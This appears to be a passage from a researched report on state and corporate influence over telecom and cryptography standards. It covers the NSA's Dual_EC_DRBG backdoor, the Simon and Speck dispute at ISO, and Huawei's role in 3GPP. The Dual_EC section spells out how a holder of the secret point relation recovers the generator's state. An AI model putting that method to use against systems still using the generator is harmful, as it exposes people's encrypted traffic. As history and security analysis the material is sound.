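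These breaches show that large companies with long experience of wiretaps failed to keep a hostile state away from sensitive interception data. They do not reveal a fault in ETSI's interface, since American bodies write their own interception standards, according to the 3GPP minutes. The FBI and CISA did not state that the hackers had started taps of their own. The hackers also took ordinary call records, which carriers would hold even without an interception duty. In December 2024 CISA advised people at high risk, such as senior officials, to use only end-to-end encrypted communications.

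CERT.at also asks how a provider that gives one democratic government readable messages could refuse the same to an authoritarian one. At present, Signal can answer that it has no means of providing them. If ETSI standardises a method and providers build it, they could refuse only on legal and political grounds, which are weaker for a company with staff or customers in the country concerned. Nokia Siemens Networks could present a product for Iran as normal partly because European governments already required similar functions at home.

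## The NSA's algorithms at ISO

ETSI's interception standards openly describe the access they give the police, but in 2005 ISO and IEC standardised an algorithm that almost certainly gave the US National Security Agency (NSA) secret access. The NSA, which breaks foreign codes and designs codes for the US government, had persuaded ISO to approve the algorithm, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. In 2014, the NSA proposed two ciphers to ISO, Simon and Speck. Experts from allied countries led the opposition, and the committee rejected both in 2018.

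### How the back door works

Encryption depends on random numbers. When a browser opens a secure connection, the two computers use some random numbers to make secret keys and send others openly as single-use labels. A computer collects a little true randomness from physical sources to make a secret starting number, which a formula called a generator turns into a long series. Anyone who learns the generator's current internal number, its "state", can calculate everything it produces afterwards.

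Dual_EC_DRBG does its calculations on an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get another. Multiplying a point P by a whole number s, written sP, means adding together s copies of P. A computer can do this quickly even when s has 256 bits, but there is no publicly known practical way for today's computers to find s from P and sP.

The standard supplies two points, P and Q. The 256-bit version works as follows:

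1. The generator holds a secret state, s₁.
2. It multiplies Q by s₁ and takes the x-coordinate of the resulting point: r₁ = x(s₁Q). It drops the first 16 bits of r₁ and releases the other 240 as random output.
3. It multiplies P by s₁, and the x-coordinate of that point becomes the next state: s₂ = x(s₁P).
4. It repeats the process with s₂.

On this curve P is always some multiple of Q, so a number d exists for which P = dQ. Outsiders cannot calculate d from the two points. But a designer who picks a secret number and uses it to make one point from the other knows d from the start, and can then use it like this:

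1. The attacker sees one output and guesses the 16 missing bits, which gives the full x-coordinate of s₁Q.
2. The equation of the curve supplies the y-coordinate, so the attacker now has the point s₁Q. Two points share each x-coordinate, but both lead to the same result.
3. The attacker multiplies this point by d. Since d(s₁Q) = s₁(dQ) = s₁P, the result is the point that the generator used for its update.
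4. The x-coordinate of s₁P is s₂, the next state.

The attacker never learns s₁ and does not need it.

Sixteen bits have 2^16, or 65,536, possible values. About half fail immediately because no point on the curve has the resulting x-coordinate. For each of the remaining 33,000 or so, the attacker calculates a possible state, predicts the next output and compares it with the real data. If the generator had dropped 128 bits instead of 16, the attacker would have faced up to 2^128 guesses, which no computer could finish.

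Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, describe tests that they and seven colleagues ran on real software. They did not know the original d, so they replaced P and Q with points of their own and attacked TLS, the protocol that protects web pages. Some programs revealed less of the generator's output than others, which left more bits to guess:

| Software | Most guesses needed | Longest time on a cluster of 16 processors |
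|---|---|---|
| RSA's BSAFE, C version | 2^16 (65,536) | 2 to 3 seconds |
| RSA's BSAFE, Java version | 2^32 (4.3 billion) | 64 minutes |
| Microsoft's SChannel, from one connection | 2^34 (17 billion) | 183 minutes |

In May 2014, the month after the researchers posted their results, former NSA technical director Richard George said that nobody had yet shown such an attack in real life.

### From an American draft to an ISO standard

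In the summer of 2003, SC 27, the security subcommittee of ISO and IEC's joint committee, had almost settled a standard for random number generators. Of the 24 voting countries, 19 approved the draft, which did not include Dual_EC_DRBG. The United States objected to the whole document and attached a 153-page replacement based on an unfinished American standard. The replacement contained Dual_EC_DRBG, with the same P and Q that later appeared in the published versions.

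The subcommittee adopted the American approach, and ISO and IEC published the standard in November 2005. The US government's standards institute, NIST, followed in June 2006. Internal NSA documents describe how the agency guided the proposal through four ISO meetings, and The New York Times reported that the agency privately called the effort "a challenge in finesse".

Few outsiders knew that the NSA had designed the generator. NIST's document named two NIST employees as its authors. But the Benton Institute's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* reports that, according to a leaked NSA document, the agency "became the sole editor". In October 2004 one of the two named authors, John Kelsey, asked Don Johnson, a colleague on the American committee, where Q came from. Johnson answered that Q was in essence the public half of a key pair whose private half was a random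 number. That private number opens the back door. Johnson added that the committee could have generated Q openly, but that the NSA had blocked the idea and forbidden him to discuss it publicly.

NIST added instructions for users who wanted to make their own points, but advised them not to. It also required the NSA's points in any product submitted for the certification that many government buyers demand. Users who distrusted those points therefore had to choose a different generator or go without certification.

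George gave an innocent explanation, saying that the NSA wanted the generator for its own use and expected nobody else to choose something so slow. He also said the agency had been happy to let others use different points. But the certification rule prevented that, and the NSA never explained publicly why it had stopped Johnson from discussing a safer way to make Q.

### The warning of 2007 and the leaks of 2013

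Researchers had criticised the generator before anyone publicly described the back door. In March 2006 the Norwegian cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen sent NIST a paper showing that its output was measurably biased, and two researchers in Eindhoven improved on that result in May. NIST approved the generator the following month without correcting the bias.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, cryptographers at Microsoft, explained the back door in a short conference talk in August 2007. They showed that whoever made the points could have kept d, but did not accuse anyone of doing so. According to Kelsey, Ferguson had already told the American committee about the problem in 2005. When the security writer Bruce Schneier urged people not to use the generator, NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and kept the standard.

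NIST had also made the back door more useful that year, apparently without realising it. Under the 2006 text, software could mix fresh data into the state before each request, which often prevented the attack. In March 2007 NIST added another state update at the end of each request, officially to protect the latest output if somebody stole the state. The change also made it possible again for an attacker to work out the next state from an output. Researchers did not notice the change until January 2014, according to *Dual EC DRBG*, a page on the Project Bullrun website maintained by Bernstein and colleagues.

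In September 2013 three news organisations published documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. ProPublica's *Revealed* describes Bullrun, a secret project that included efforts to weaken the encryption standards software developers used. A budget document for a programme costing about $250 million a year included money to "influence policies, standards, and specification" for commercial encryption. The New York Times reported that NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the flaw in the generator.

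Nobody outside the NSA has published d, and the agency does not confirm that the leaked documents are genuine. But an innocent explanation would have to account for the agency making the points in secret, opposing an open method of making them and, according to the documents, having a programme to weaken standards.

NIST advised against using the generator as soon as the reports appeared. NIST (2014) then removed it from the draft of a revised standard, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence, and confirmed the removal in the final version a year later. In December 2013 the ISO subcommittee published *A Cautionary Note on the Use of ISO/IEC 18031:2011* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27, 2013), which warned users about the supplied points and opened a review. By 2017 ISO had retracted its endorsement, possibly through a correction it issued in 2014. The foreword to the next full edition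 (ISO, 2025) lists the generator's removal among the changes since 2011.

### The payment to RSA

The generator was slow and widely criticised, which should have limited its use, but RSA, an American security contractor, had made it the default in BSAFE, a toolkit that other companies built into their products.

Citing two sources familiar with the contract, Menn (2013) reported for Reuters in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* that RSA had received $10 million under a contract that made the generator the default. The sum was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned the previous year. In a longer version of the report, iTnews' *RSA paid $10m by NSA for encryption backdoor*, former employees said that business managers had handled the deal and that nobody raised an alarm. Several thought government officials had misled the company.

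RSA "categorically" denied that it had made a secret contract to include a generator it knew to be flawed. It said it had made the generator its default in 2004, when people in the industry still trusted the NSA to strengthen encryption, and that customers could always select another. RSA also said it had relied on NIST's judgement after the 2007 warning.

The statement did not mention the $10 million. In a published analysis, CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, accepted that RSA probably did not know of the flaw when it signed, but pointed out that NIST had never recommended any generator as the default. RSA's reliance on NIST could therefore explain why it kept Dual_EC_DRBG as an option after 2007, but not why the generator remained the default.

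At least nine speakers withdrew from RSA's 2014 conference in protest, according to ASIS International's *RSA Executive Chairman Addresses NSA Allegations at Cyber Conference* (2014).

### Simon and Speck

The NSA published Simon and Speck in June 2013. They are block ciphers, like the one in China's WAPI, and the agency designed them for cheap devices with little computing power. Each came in ten versions, with block sizes from 32 to 128 bits.

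Tomer Ashur and Atul Luykx, cryptographers at the Belgian university KU Leuven, opposed the NSA's Simon and Speck ciphers in the ISO discussions. In *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck*, they recall that NIST encouraged the NSA to take its new algorithms to conferences and outside standards bodies. They add that an ISO standard also has a trade benefit under WTO rules.

In October 2014 the United States proposed both ciphers to SC 27, the subcommittee that had approved Dual_EC_DRBG. Two of the ciphers' NSA designers became the project's editors, so they handled the objections to their own work. In the first consultation, Russia and the United States supported the ciphers, while Germany and Norway opposed them.

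Delegates mainly asked for a design rationale, a paper in which designers explain their choices and report the attacks they have tried. Cryptographers normally publish one with a new cipher, but the NSA had not. At a meeting in Jaipur in October 2015, one of the designers argued that providing one was not the designers' job. Opponents recall that another NSA delegate called Dual_EC_DRBG the elephant in the room, said the agency had apologised for it, and suggested that everyone move on.

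A German delegate, Christian Wenzel-Benner, then wrote to dozens of cryptographers for support. He told them that all seven German experts were "very concerned", according to *NSA backs down in encryption row*, a Reuters investigation republished by iTnews. He asked how companies could trust ISO's algorithms if they came from an organisation that had recently compromised an ISO standard.

The NSA made a concession on block size. A cipher becomes unsafe when encrypted blocks start to repeat, because each repeat reveals something about the original data. Repeats become likely after about 2^24 blocks (100 megabytes) with 48-bit blocks and about 2^32 blocks (34 gigabytes) with 64-bit blocks, and a busy connection can reach even the larger amount. In 2016 researchers demonstrated an attack on web traffic that exploits these repeats. The editors removed the 48-bit versions that October, and in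 April 2017, at a meeting in Hamilton, New Zealand, they dropped every version with blocks shorter than 128 bits.

The agency also produced a 22-page paper that it called a design rationale. In it, the NSA summarised attacks that outside researchers had published and said it agreed with their results, but included almost nothing about its own analysis. Block ciphers work in many rounds, and the safety margin is the share of rounds that the best attack cannot break. The NSA's main claim was that this margin averaged about 30% and was more than 25% in every case. When ISO experts combined other figures in the same paper, they got less than 30% for almost every version of Simon and no more than 18% for any version of Speck. The NSA replied that the experts had treated a cautious upper limit as an estimate, and it halved the figure in question for Simon.

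National bodies voted three times on whether to move the ciphers to the next stage, which normally required two-thirds of the votes cast:

| Ballot | Yes | No | Yes, as a share of votes cast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 to February 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65% | One vote short |
| Mid-2017 | 15 | 7 | 68% | Enough votes, but objections remained |
| December 2017 to February 2018 | 14 | 8 | 64% | Too few votes |

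The project could have gone forward after the second ballot, but at a meeting in Berlin in October 2017 opponents asked the NSA whether it had known in 2013 about all the attacks that academics later published, and whether it knew of others. The agency's delegates refused to answer. The meeting decided that serious opposition continued and called the third ballot. In April 2018, in Wuhan, eight of the sixteen countries present voted to cancel the project, four wanted another ballot and four abstained. SC 27 later confirmed the cancellation.

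### The NSA's defence

Neal Ziring, a technical director at the NSA, told Tech Monitor after the rejection that the agency had analysed both ciphers for several years and that academics had studied them since 2014. He called them "good block ciphers with solid security". He said the NSA wanted an ISO standard because it was often the best way to get strong algorithms into the commercial products that national security depends on.

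The public evidence mostly supports him on security. Academics had broken shortened versions of the ciphers but not the full ones. The working group said its decision was not a judgement on their security or quality. Schneier, one of the NSA's best-known critics, doubted that the ciphers had back doors.

Simon and Speck also offered much less room for a backdoor than Dual_EC_DRBG did. They consist of a few simple operations on bits, and neither has a pair of unexplained points with a secret relation between them. Ashur complained, however, that the NSA would not explain some constants in the part of Simon that prepares the key. A more realistic worry was that the NSA knew of an attack that nobody else had found. The agency said it could not release its internal analysis, and it may have had a good reason, since it uses the same skills against foreign ciphers. But the committee then had to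 take the agency's word, and many delegates were unwilling to do that after 2013.

The NSA's case for needing Simon and Speck was weaker. ISO had already standardised two lightweight ciphers, PRESENT and CLEFIA. Ashur and Luykx thought that AES, the usual cipher for ordinary computers, was good enough for most small devices too. Curtis Dukes, who led the NSA's defensive division until 2017, told Reuters that there were "probably some legitimate questions" about whether anyone needed the NSA's ciphers.

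### What stopped the second attempt

Published research gave the opponents their arguments, let them check the NSA's claims about safety margins, and led the agency to give up the small block sizes. But research alone could not have stopped the ciphers. Gjøsteen, Shumow and Ferguson had published more damaging findings about Dual_EC_DRBG, which still remained a standard for years.

The critics of Simon and Speck also sat on national delegations, with Ashur representing Belgium. Germany, Japan and Israel, all friendly to the United States, still opposed the ciphers after the 2017 compromise. Approval needed a two-thirds majority, so eight countries were enough to block it. But many national bodies lacked cryptographers and either abstained or approved drafts by default, so opponents had to approach them one at a time. In the first ballot, 26 abstained. At least one expert thought in 2017 that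 the NSA had already won, and ESMT's *The NSA still gets their way when it comes to cryptographic standards*, a post on the Berlin business school's blog, called the compromise a clear defeat for cryptographers.

Delegates were willing to do this work because they remembered Dual_EC_DRBG. Without the Snowden documents, they might have taken the NSA's silence about its methods for ordinary caution. Opponents announced the result in a talk titled *How we avoided a second Dual EC DRBG fiasco* (Ashur and Luykx, 2018). Even Chris Mitchell, a British delegate who supported the ciphers, said that trust in US government participants was "now non-existent".

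The agency's behaviour may have lost it the last few votes. Ashur accused its delegates of telling half-truths and attacking critics as incompetent, and said that Russian and Chinese delegates were "much more cooperative" in answering concerns about their own algorithms. This is an opponent's account, but Reuters' witnesses also described NSA officials questioning their critics' expertise in Jaipur.

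Covert influence on standards is therefore not limited to authoritarian states. V-Dem and the Economist Intelligence Unit both classed the United States as a democracy while Dual_EC_DRBG was an approved standard, yet the NSA did more damage at ISO than China did with WAPI, which never passed. The votes on Simon and Speck did not follow type of government either, since Russia supported the NSA in the first consultation and Germany opposed it.

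Living in a democracy helped people find out what had happened. Campaigners and a member of Congress used freedom of information requests to obtain the e-mails about P and Q, and NIST opened its procedures to public review. But this happened only after an unauthorised leak, which came six years after Shumow and Ferguson had publicly explained the problem.

### Approval for radio tags

The cancellation applied only to SC 27. SC 31, another subcommittee of the same joint committee, adopted both ciphers about six months later. It writes standards for barcodes and the radio tags that shops and armies use to track goods. ISO (2018) dates the Simon standard to October, while the NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* gives November for both.

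The NSA's ciphers succeeded in SC 31, which specialises in tags, after failing in the committee that specialises in cryptography, and this fits the definition of forum shopping. However, the ciphers' supporters were probably pursuing both routes at once rather than reacting to the defeat in Wuhan. Under ISO's current rules, the comment period and ballots for a new standard take about six months, not counting drafting, so SC 31 had almost certainly started before April 2018. No published document shows that the supporters chose SC 31 because they expected less resistance there.

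SC 31 also had a technical reason to accept them. Tags have very little power or circuitry for encryption, but without it an attacker can imitate them or alter their data. A tag sends so little data that it would hardly ever reach the 34 gigabytes at which 64-bit blocks start to repeat.

SC 31 reissued the standards for Speck (ISO, 2026) and Simon (Institute for Standardization of Serbia, 2026) in March 2026. Both still allow the 64-bit and 96-bit blocks that the NSA gave up in Hamilton. A buyer who sees an ISO/IEC number on a tag's specification cannot easily tell that the organisations' own cryptography experts rejected the same ciphers, and the NSA's announcement of the tag standards does not mention the rejection.

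## Huawei in mobile standards and the rules made to limit it

Huawei has sent more people to 3GPP, the IETF and IEEE's Wi-Fi group than any other company. Some American officials regard that presence as a danger in itself. Christopher Krebs, then head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, told the Senate that employees of Huawei and China Mobile held key posts at the ITU and 3GPP and might steer both bodies towards standards that favoured their companies. Since 2019 the United States, the European Union and 3GPP have changed rules that affect Huawei's part in setting standards.

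### Contributions and patents

A contribution to 3GPP can be the design of a new radio technique or a correction of a few words. IEEE ComSoc's *ABI Research* (2023) reproduces a count of 5G contributions by ABI Research, a market research company. These are the six most active companies:

| Company | Submitted | Approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 43,753 | 15,266 | 35% |
| Ericsson | 36,375 | 11,601 | 32% |
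| Nokia | 23,112 | 7,553 | 33% |
| Qualcomm | 18,471 | 5,523 | 30% |
| Samsung | 16,464 | 3,548 | 22% |
| ZTE | 15,291 | 3,415 | 22% |

Huawei submitted 22% of the combined contributions from the eleven companies on the full list, and 28% of those that 3GPP approved. The four Chinese members of the list (Huawei, ZTE, vivo and the research academy CATT) together account for about 39% of both submitted and approved contributions.

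ABI Research itself warned that counting contributions is not enough to identify the leaders. Many papers are never discussed. At one meeting in August 2016, 3GPP's radio group dealt with 41 papers on a single subject and did not take up 56 others. Companies may also submit papers for reasons that have little to do with the standard. Barrett (2024) notes in *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* that the Chinese state has offered subsidies or tax credits based on how many proposals a company submits or how many experts it sends.

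Approved contributions are a better measure, but a simple count gives a minor correction the same weight as a major feature. *An NLP-Driven Analysis of Technical Contributions and Governance Influence in 5G* (Xu, 2025), a student thesis at Utrecht University, tries to correct for this by sorting the change requests for Release 18, the first version of "5G Advanced", into four levels of impact. A large language model helped to label a sample, and a smaller model trained on those labels classified the rest. Huawei, Nokia and Ericsson ranked highest, and China led among countries. Huawei's strong position therefore does not depend only on minor corrections. But a weighted count still cannot show whether Huawei overcame opposition or wrote up changes that everyone already wanted.

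Patents show who can earn money from a standard. LexisNexis' *Who Is Leading the 5G Patent Race?* (2026) counted more than 66,000 active, granted patent families that their owners had declared to ETSI as relevant to 5G by October 2025. A patent family is a group of patents on the same invention in different countries. Huawei ranked first in the number of families and in technical contributions to 3GPP, and second to Qualcomm in patent value, which LexisNexis estimates from citations and the countries covered. ZTE ranked sixth on all three measures, according to MLex (2026).

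Patent owners declare which of their own patents are essential to a standard, and ETSI does not check these claims. Owners have good reason to declare too many. LexisNexis puts royalties for mobile technology at $15 billion to $20 billion a year, so each percentage point is worth at least $150 million. It also found errors of about 18% in ETSI's raw data, though it sells a corrected version and so benefits from reporting them. Even an essential patent is weak evidence that its owner controls the standard, since a committee may have chosen the technique on its merits.

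### Chairs and secretariats

The chair of a working group decides whether the members have reached consensus and whether to call a vote, and can delay a discussion. *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations* (Baron and Kanevskaia, 2021) examines how people get these posts, using 310,685 attendance records for 43,209 people at 3GPP and the IETF. Personal experience and expertise mattered most in both bodies. Working for a leading company also improved a person's chances at the IETF, where people officially take part as individuals, but made no significant difference at 3GPP, where they openly represent companies. The findings give little support to the alarm about Huawei, even though two of its competitors, Qualcomm and Intel, helped to fund the research centre behind the study.

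A second study by the same researchers, *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* (2023), added IEEE's Wi-Fi group. In all three bodies, the Chinese share of chairs was well below the Chinese share of attendees, and most attendees still came from Western countries. Huawei had more chairs than its attendance would predict, but so did other large companies. Huawei had also recruited far more people with standards experience than any other company had. Experience is the best predictor of becoming a chair, so Huawei can gain posts by hiring experienced people even where working for Huawei gives a candidate no advantage.

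Other counts go by the home country of the employer or, at ISO and IEC, by the national body that holds the post:

| Body | Posts counted | China's share | Earlier share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3GPP | Chairs and vice-chairs | 34% (19 of 56) in 2025 | 17% in 2012, 36% in 2021 |
| ISO | Committee secretariats and working group convenors | About 11% in 2023 | 21 posts in 1998, against 373 in 2023 |
| IEC | Committee secretariats | 7.6% in 2024 | 3.2% in 2012 |

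The earlier 3GPP figures come from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, and the latest come from the list of officials that 3GPP (2025) published in November 2025. Chinese companies then held five of the 18 chairs and 14 of the 38 vice-chairs, or six chairs if Motorola Mobility, which belongs to the Chinese company Lenovo, is counted. Huawei held four posts, down from six in 2021, while Samsung held six.

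These shares look higher than the Baron and Kanevskaia findings suggest, partly because they include vice-chairs, who have less power. The two methods also classify some people differently. A European who works for Huawei counts as Chinese if researchers go by employer, but not if they go by the person's own country.

Under 3GPP's rules, a working group's chair and vice-chair should not come from the same region unless nobody else is available. But Chinese companies hold both the chair and a vice-chair post in four groups. 3GPP may have used the exception, or the companies may have joined through different regional partners.

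Barrett found that China had risen steeply from a low base at ISO and IEC. In 2023 China held the third-largest number of ISO leadership posts, but members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, still held 84%. At IEC, China ranked sixth. Barrett compared these posts with each country's patents and scientific articles and concluded that China's rise mostly reflected its economic growth and innovation, while European countries had more posts than their output would predict. He did not think China had captured either organisation so far, though he thought the risk could grow.

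A secretariat organises a committee's work but does not decide the standard's content. The totals cover every subject from food to shipping containers, so they are weak evidence about telecommunications or AI. They also do not show who pays the experts, since an American company can have employees on the German, British and Australian delegations. Barrett could not explain why Iran took up 149 additional committee memberships at ISO between 2017 and 2024, more than any other country he compared.

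*Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* cites earlier studies that found a growing Chinese share of leadership posts at the ITU, but gives no percentage. The number of posts a country holds there partly reflects ITU rules designed to spread them out. A study group chair may serve only two terms, a member may not nominate both the chair and a vice-chair of the same group, and the ITU takes geographical balance into account.

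### The choice of channel codes for 5G

In 2016 Huawei tried to get its preferred method adopted for the channel code, one of the most basic parts of 5G. Radio noise corrupts some of the bits that a phone sends or receives. A channel code adds extra bits, calculated from the message, so that the receiver can find and correct the errors.

3GPP's radio group considered three methods. Turbo codes already worked in 3G and 4G. Robert Gallager invented low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes at MIT in the early 1960s, and Wi-Fi already used them. They suit high speeds because a chip can carry out their many small checks at the same time. Polar codes, which the Turkish engineer Erdal Arıkan published in 2009, were the newest, and Huawei had invested heavily in them.

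A small example shows how polar codes work. Suppose a channel loses half of all bits at random. To send two bits, u₁ and u₂, the sender transmits u₁ + u₂ (0 if the two are equal, 1 if they differ) and u₂.

1. To work out u₁, the receiver needs both transmitted bits. It fails with probability 1 − (½)² = ¾.
2. Once it knows u₁, it can work out u₂ from either transmitted bit. It fails only if both are lost, with probability (½)² = ¼.

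u₂ has become more reliable and u₁ less reliable, though the channel is no better overall. If the sender repeats this step on longer and longer blocks, almost every position becomes either nearly perfect or nearly useless. The sender puts the message in the good positions and fills the bad ones with values the receiver already knows. Arıkan proved that the share of good positions approaches the theoretical maximum for the channel, which is one half in this example.

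At first, Chinese companies were split, and each side had supporters from several countries. In August 2016 ZTE, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo supported LDPC, along with Qualcomm, Samsung, Nokia and Intel. Huawei's supporters included China Mobile, China Unicom, Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telecom Italia. Ericsson, LG and Orange wanted to keep turbo codes and use LDPC only for the highest speeds.

The group planned to choose a code for the main data channel at its Lisbon meeting that October. Two days before the meeting, Huawei (2016) announced that polar codes had reached 27 gigabits per second in a field trial, and said the codes could serve all three main uses of 5G. Its opponents were not convinced. *WF on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016), a proposal by the British chip-design company AccelerComm, also signed by Ericsson, Orange, LG and others, warned of "significant risk" because nobody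 had yet built polar codes into a commercial product. It also raised concerns about flexible LDPC designs.

Much of the technical evidence came from companies with a stake in the result. According to a summary reproduced in a Chinese blog post, *华为主推的Polar Code提案内容*, the claim that polar codes could decode a block of any length within 16 microseconds rested on a Huawei paper, and the same claim for LDPC on a Qualcomm paper.

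In Lisbon the group chose LDPC for long blocks of data. At its next meeting, in Reno, Nevada, in November, it chose LDPC for short blocks as well and polar codes for the control channel, which carries instructions such as when a phone may transmit. Very short control messages use simpler codes. Companies showed their support by signing rival proposals, and the group settled on a compromise without a formal ballot, although press reports often describe the decision as a vote. Signals Research Group's *The Politics of 5G Standardization* (2016), by analysts who attended the Reno meeting, called the result "an agreement of sorts".

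By then more Chinese companies supported Huawei's proposal, including ZTE, OPPO and Xiaomi, which had backed LDPC in August, according to the blog post on the Reno meeting. This could reflect national coordination or simply bargaining, since LDPC had already been chosen for the long blocks and its supporters had less to lose. There is better evidence of pressure from 2018, when Chinese internet users accused Lenovo of betraying the country by supporting LDPC in Lisbon. Lenovo answered that it had backed polar codes in Reno, and Huawei publicly thanked it.

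Huawei made the most contributions and had the support of China's largest operators and several European ones, but it could not get its choice adopted for the data channel, which carries nearly all of a network's traffic. Every 5G phone and base station must still use polar codes, though, so Huawei's patents on them apply to the whole market. The result also made technical sense, because polar codes work well for short messages.

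### The American blacklist and the standards exemption

On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department added Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates to the Entity List, an export blacklist of organisations that it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Anyone sending a listed organisation goods, software or technology covered by American export rules needs a licence. "Technology" includes spoken information, so an American engineer who explained an unpublished design at a 3GPP meeting with Huawei in the room might have been exporting it illegally.

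The department saw the problem at once, but took five years to settle it:

| Date | What the Commerce Department did |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | Temporarily allowed work with Huawei on 5G standards |
| August 2019 | Dropped this permission, saying that existing rules were enough |
| June 2020 | Let companies share low-level technology with Huawei in standards organisations |
| September 2022 | Extended the exemption to everyone on the Entity List and added some software and encryption technology |
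| July 2024 | Took such exchanges outside the export rules and widened the definition of standards work |

For a short time in 2019, 3GPP's chairs even had to open meetings with a statement about complying with American export rules.

The 2020 exemption covered only Huawei and its affiliates, so a company could safely discuss a draft with Huawei but not with another listed firm, such as the camera maker Dahua. Delegates sometimes did not know who would be at a meeting until they arrived, according to an explanation quoted in WTTL's *Standards Export Control Rule Published*. In most of the 22 relevant comments on the 2020 rule, commenters told the department that the uncertainty remained.

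The second exemption, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorization of Certain “Items” to Entities on the Entity List* (2022), set three conditions. The technology or software had to be low-level or concern encryption functions, the exchange had to be part of standards work, and the participants had to intend to publish the standard. A private conversation about anything else still needed a licence. The law firm Gesmer Updegrove, which had commented on the earlier rule, concluded in *Dept. of Commerce Gives Industry What It Asked For Regarding Entity List* (2022) that most standards bodies could now fully admit any listed company.

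The 2022 exemption left a gap because it did not lift other export restrictions based on who would use a technology and for what purpose. Since June 2020, the government had listed more than 400 further organisations under such restrictions. The 2024 rule was meant to close this gap.

The blacklist had limited American companies in these meetings more than it limited Huawei, which kept attending. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), the Commerce Department office that runs the list, admitted that American firms had stopped sharing information in standards bodies and that these bodies had begun to see the United States as a poor place to meet. It concluded that losing American influence over standards was a far greater threat to national security than letting listed companies see some low-level technology. The bureau relied largely on comments from companies and standards bodies that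 wanted looser rules, so the extent of the damage is uncertain. 3GPP has since returned to American cities, with meetings in Dallas and Baltimore scheduled for late 2025.

### IEEE's ban on Huawei reviewers

IEEE, which is based in New York, responded to the blacklist within a week. On 22 May 2019 it issued a statement on members who worked for listed companies and barred Huawei's staff from reviewing or editing papers for its journals. Peer review is separate from standards work, but IEEE also writes the Wi-Fi standards, and its Chinese members took the ban as a sign of how it would treat them.

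When the ban became widely known a week later, the China Computer Federation suspended cooperation with IEEE's publications division, according to siliconindia's *Science publisher IEEE lifts ban on Huawei reviewers*. Zhang Haixia, a professor at Peking University, resigned from two IEEE editorial boards. On 2 June, eleven days after the first statement, IEEE's president announced in *IEEE Lifts Restrictions on Editorial and Peer Review Activities* (Moura, 2019) that Huawei's employees could review and edit papers again. The chair of the Wi-Fi group forwarded the message to the group's members.

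IEEE said the US government had clarified that export controls did not apply to its publishing. It had therefore excluded people because of their employer when the law did not require it. As an American organisation that feared prosecution, IEEE had reason to be cautious, but the episode supported the view that the US government could decide who took part in an international body based in the United States.

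### Voting rules at ETSI and 3GPP

The European Union limited the power of companies in general. In its standardisation strategy of February 2022, the European Commission complained that ETSI gave "uneven voting power to certain corporate interests", and that some multinationals had more votes than the national bodies that represent everyone with an interest in a standard. The EU then adopted Regulation 2022/2480, which has applied since July 2023. It covers the standards that the Commission requests to support EU law, and reserves three decisions for the national standardisation bodies of EU and associated European countries:

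- whether to accept or refuse the Commission's request
- whether to start the new projects needed to fulfil it
- whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standard

The regulation does not name Huawei or China. Ericsson, Nokia, Qualcomm and Apple also lost their votes on these decisions. All of them can still propose and draft text. The regulation probably has little effect on Huawei's role in mobile networks, because 3GPP produces most 5G specifications without a request from the Commission. It matters more for standards that help companies prove they comply with European law, where a foreign supplier could otherwise have voted on the test for its own products.

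3GPP's voting caps also apply to every company, including Huawei's Western and Korean rivals. The steering group introduced them in 2023, and 3GPP added them to its voting software in February 2024, according to 3GPP's *Elections and Technical Votes*. ATIS, the North American partner, submitted a paper titled "Reminder on the Need for Balance in TSGs and WGs" to the same steering group meeting, according to WhatTheSpec, a search site for 3GPP documents.

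Most of 3GPP's current leaders won their posts in 2025, after the caps took effect, yet China's share of posts has barely changed since 2021. Huawei holds fewer posts than before, but this may have nothing to do with the caps, because Samsung also lost a post and elections depend heavily on the individual candidates.

### New restrictions and 6G

Governments have since focused on Huawei's products. In May 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission voted to stop recognising test laboratories controlled by Huawei and other companies that it considers a security risk. These laboratories can no longer certify that equipment meets American requirements. That year the FUTURE Networks Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, proposed a 6G task force that would report on standards work, among other subjects, and exclude companies under the influence of a foreign adversary.

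In November 2025 the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that Germany would not allow any Chinese components in its 6G network, a much firmer position than it had taken on 5G. *The "Huawei Saga" in Europe revisited* (Rühlig, 2025) draws lessons for 6G from the long dispute over 5G. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a law that would require mobile operators to remove key components from "high-risk suppliers" within 36 months of the EU listing them. The proposal did not name Huawei, but officials had long used the term for Huawei and ZTE.

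Huawei can help write the 6G specifications at 3GPP even if a country such as Germany bans its equipment. If 3GPP adopts a technique that Huawei has patented, Ericsson and Nokia will need a licence to use it in the networks that replace Huawei's. Bans could still weaken Huawei's influence over time, because selling less equipment would leave it with less money and less reason to send engineers to meetings. But Huawei's large home market would make this effect slow at best.

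European researchers expect China to remain active in mobile standard-setting. *Standardisation in practice*, by the Dutch think tank Clingendael, describes growing coordination between Chinese telecom companies, state-linked institutes and experts at the ITU and 3GPP. It names 6G as an area where China is shaping future drafts.

### The Chinese objection

The Chinese government says such restrictions turn technical and commercial questions into political ones. Huawei made a similar argument against the European proposal of January 2026. It said judging suppliers by their country of origin, rather than by evidence and technical standards, would violate the EU's principles of fairness and its WTO obligations.

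The objection is strong against the early American rules, which the US government later decided were a mistake. *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* says, more neutrally, that excluding particular companies departs from the principle of openness, and that measures against Chinese influence can themselves look like government interference in private standards bodies. The objection is much weaker against the changes at ETSI and 3GPP, which apply the same limits to Western companies.

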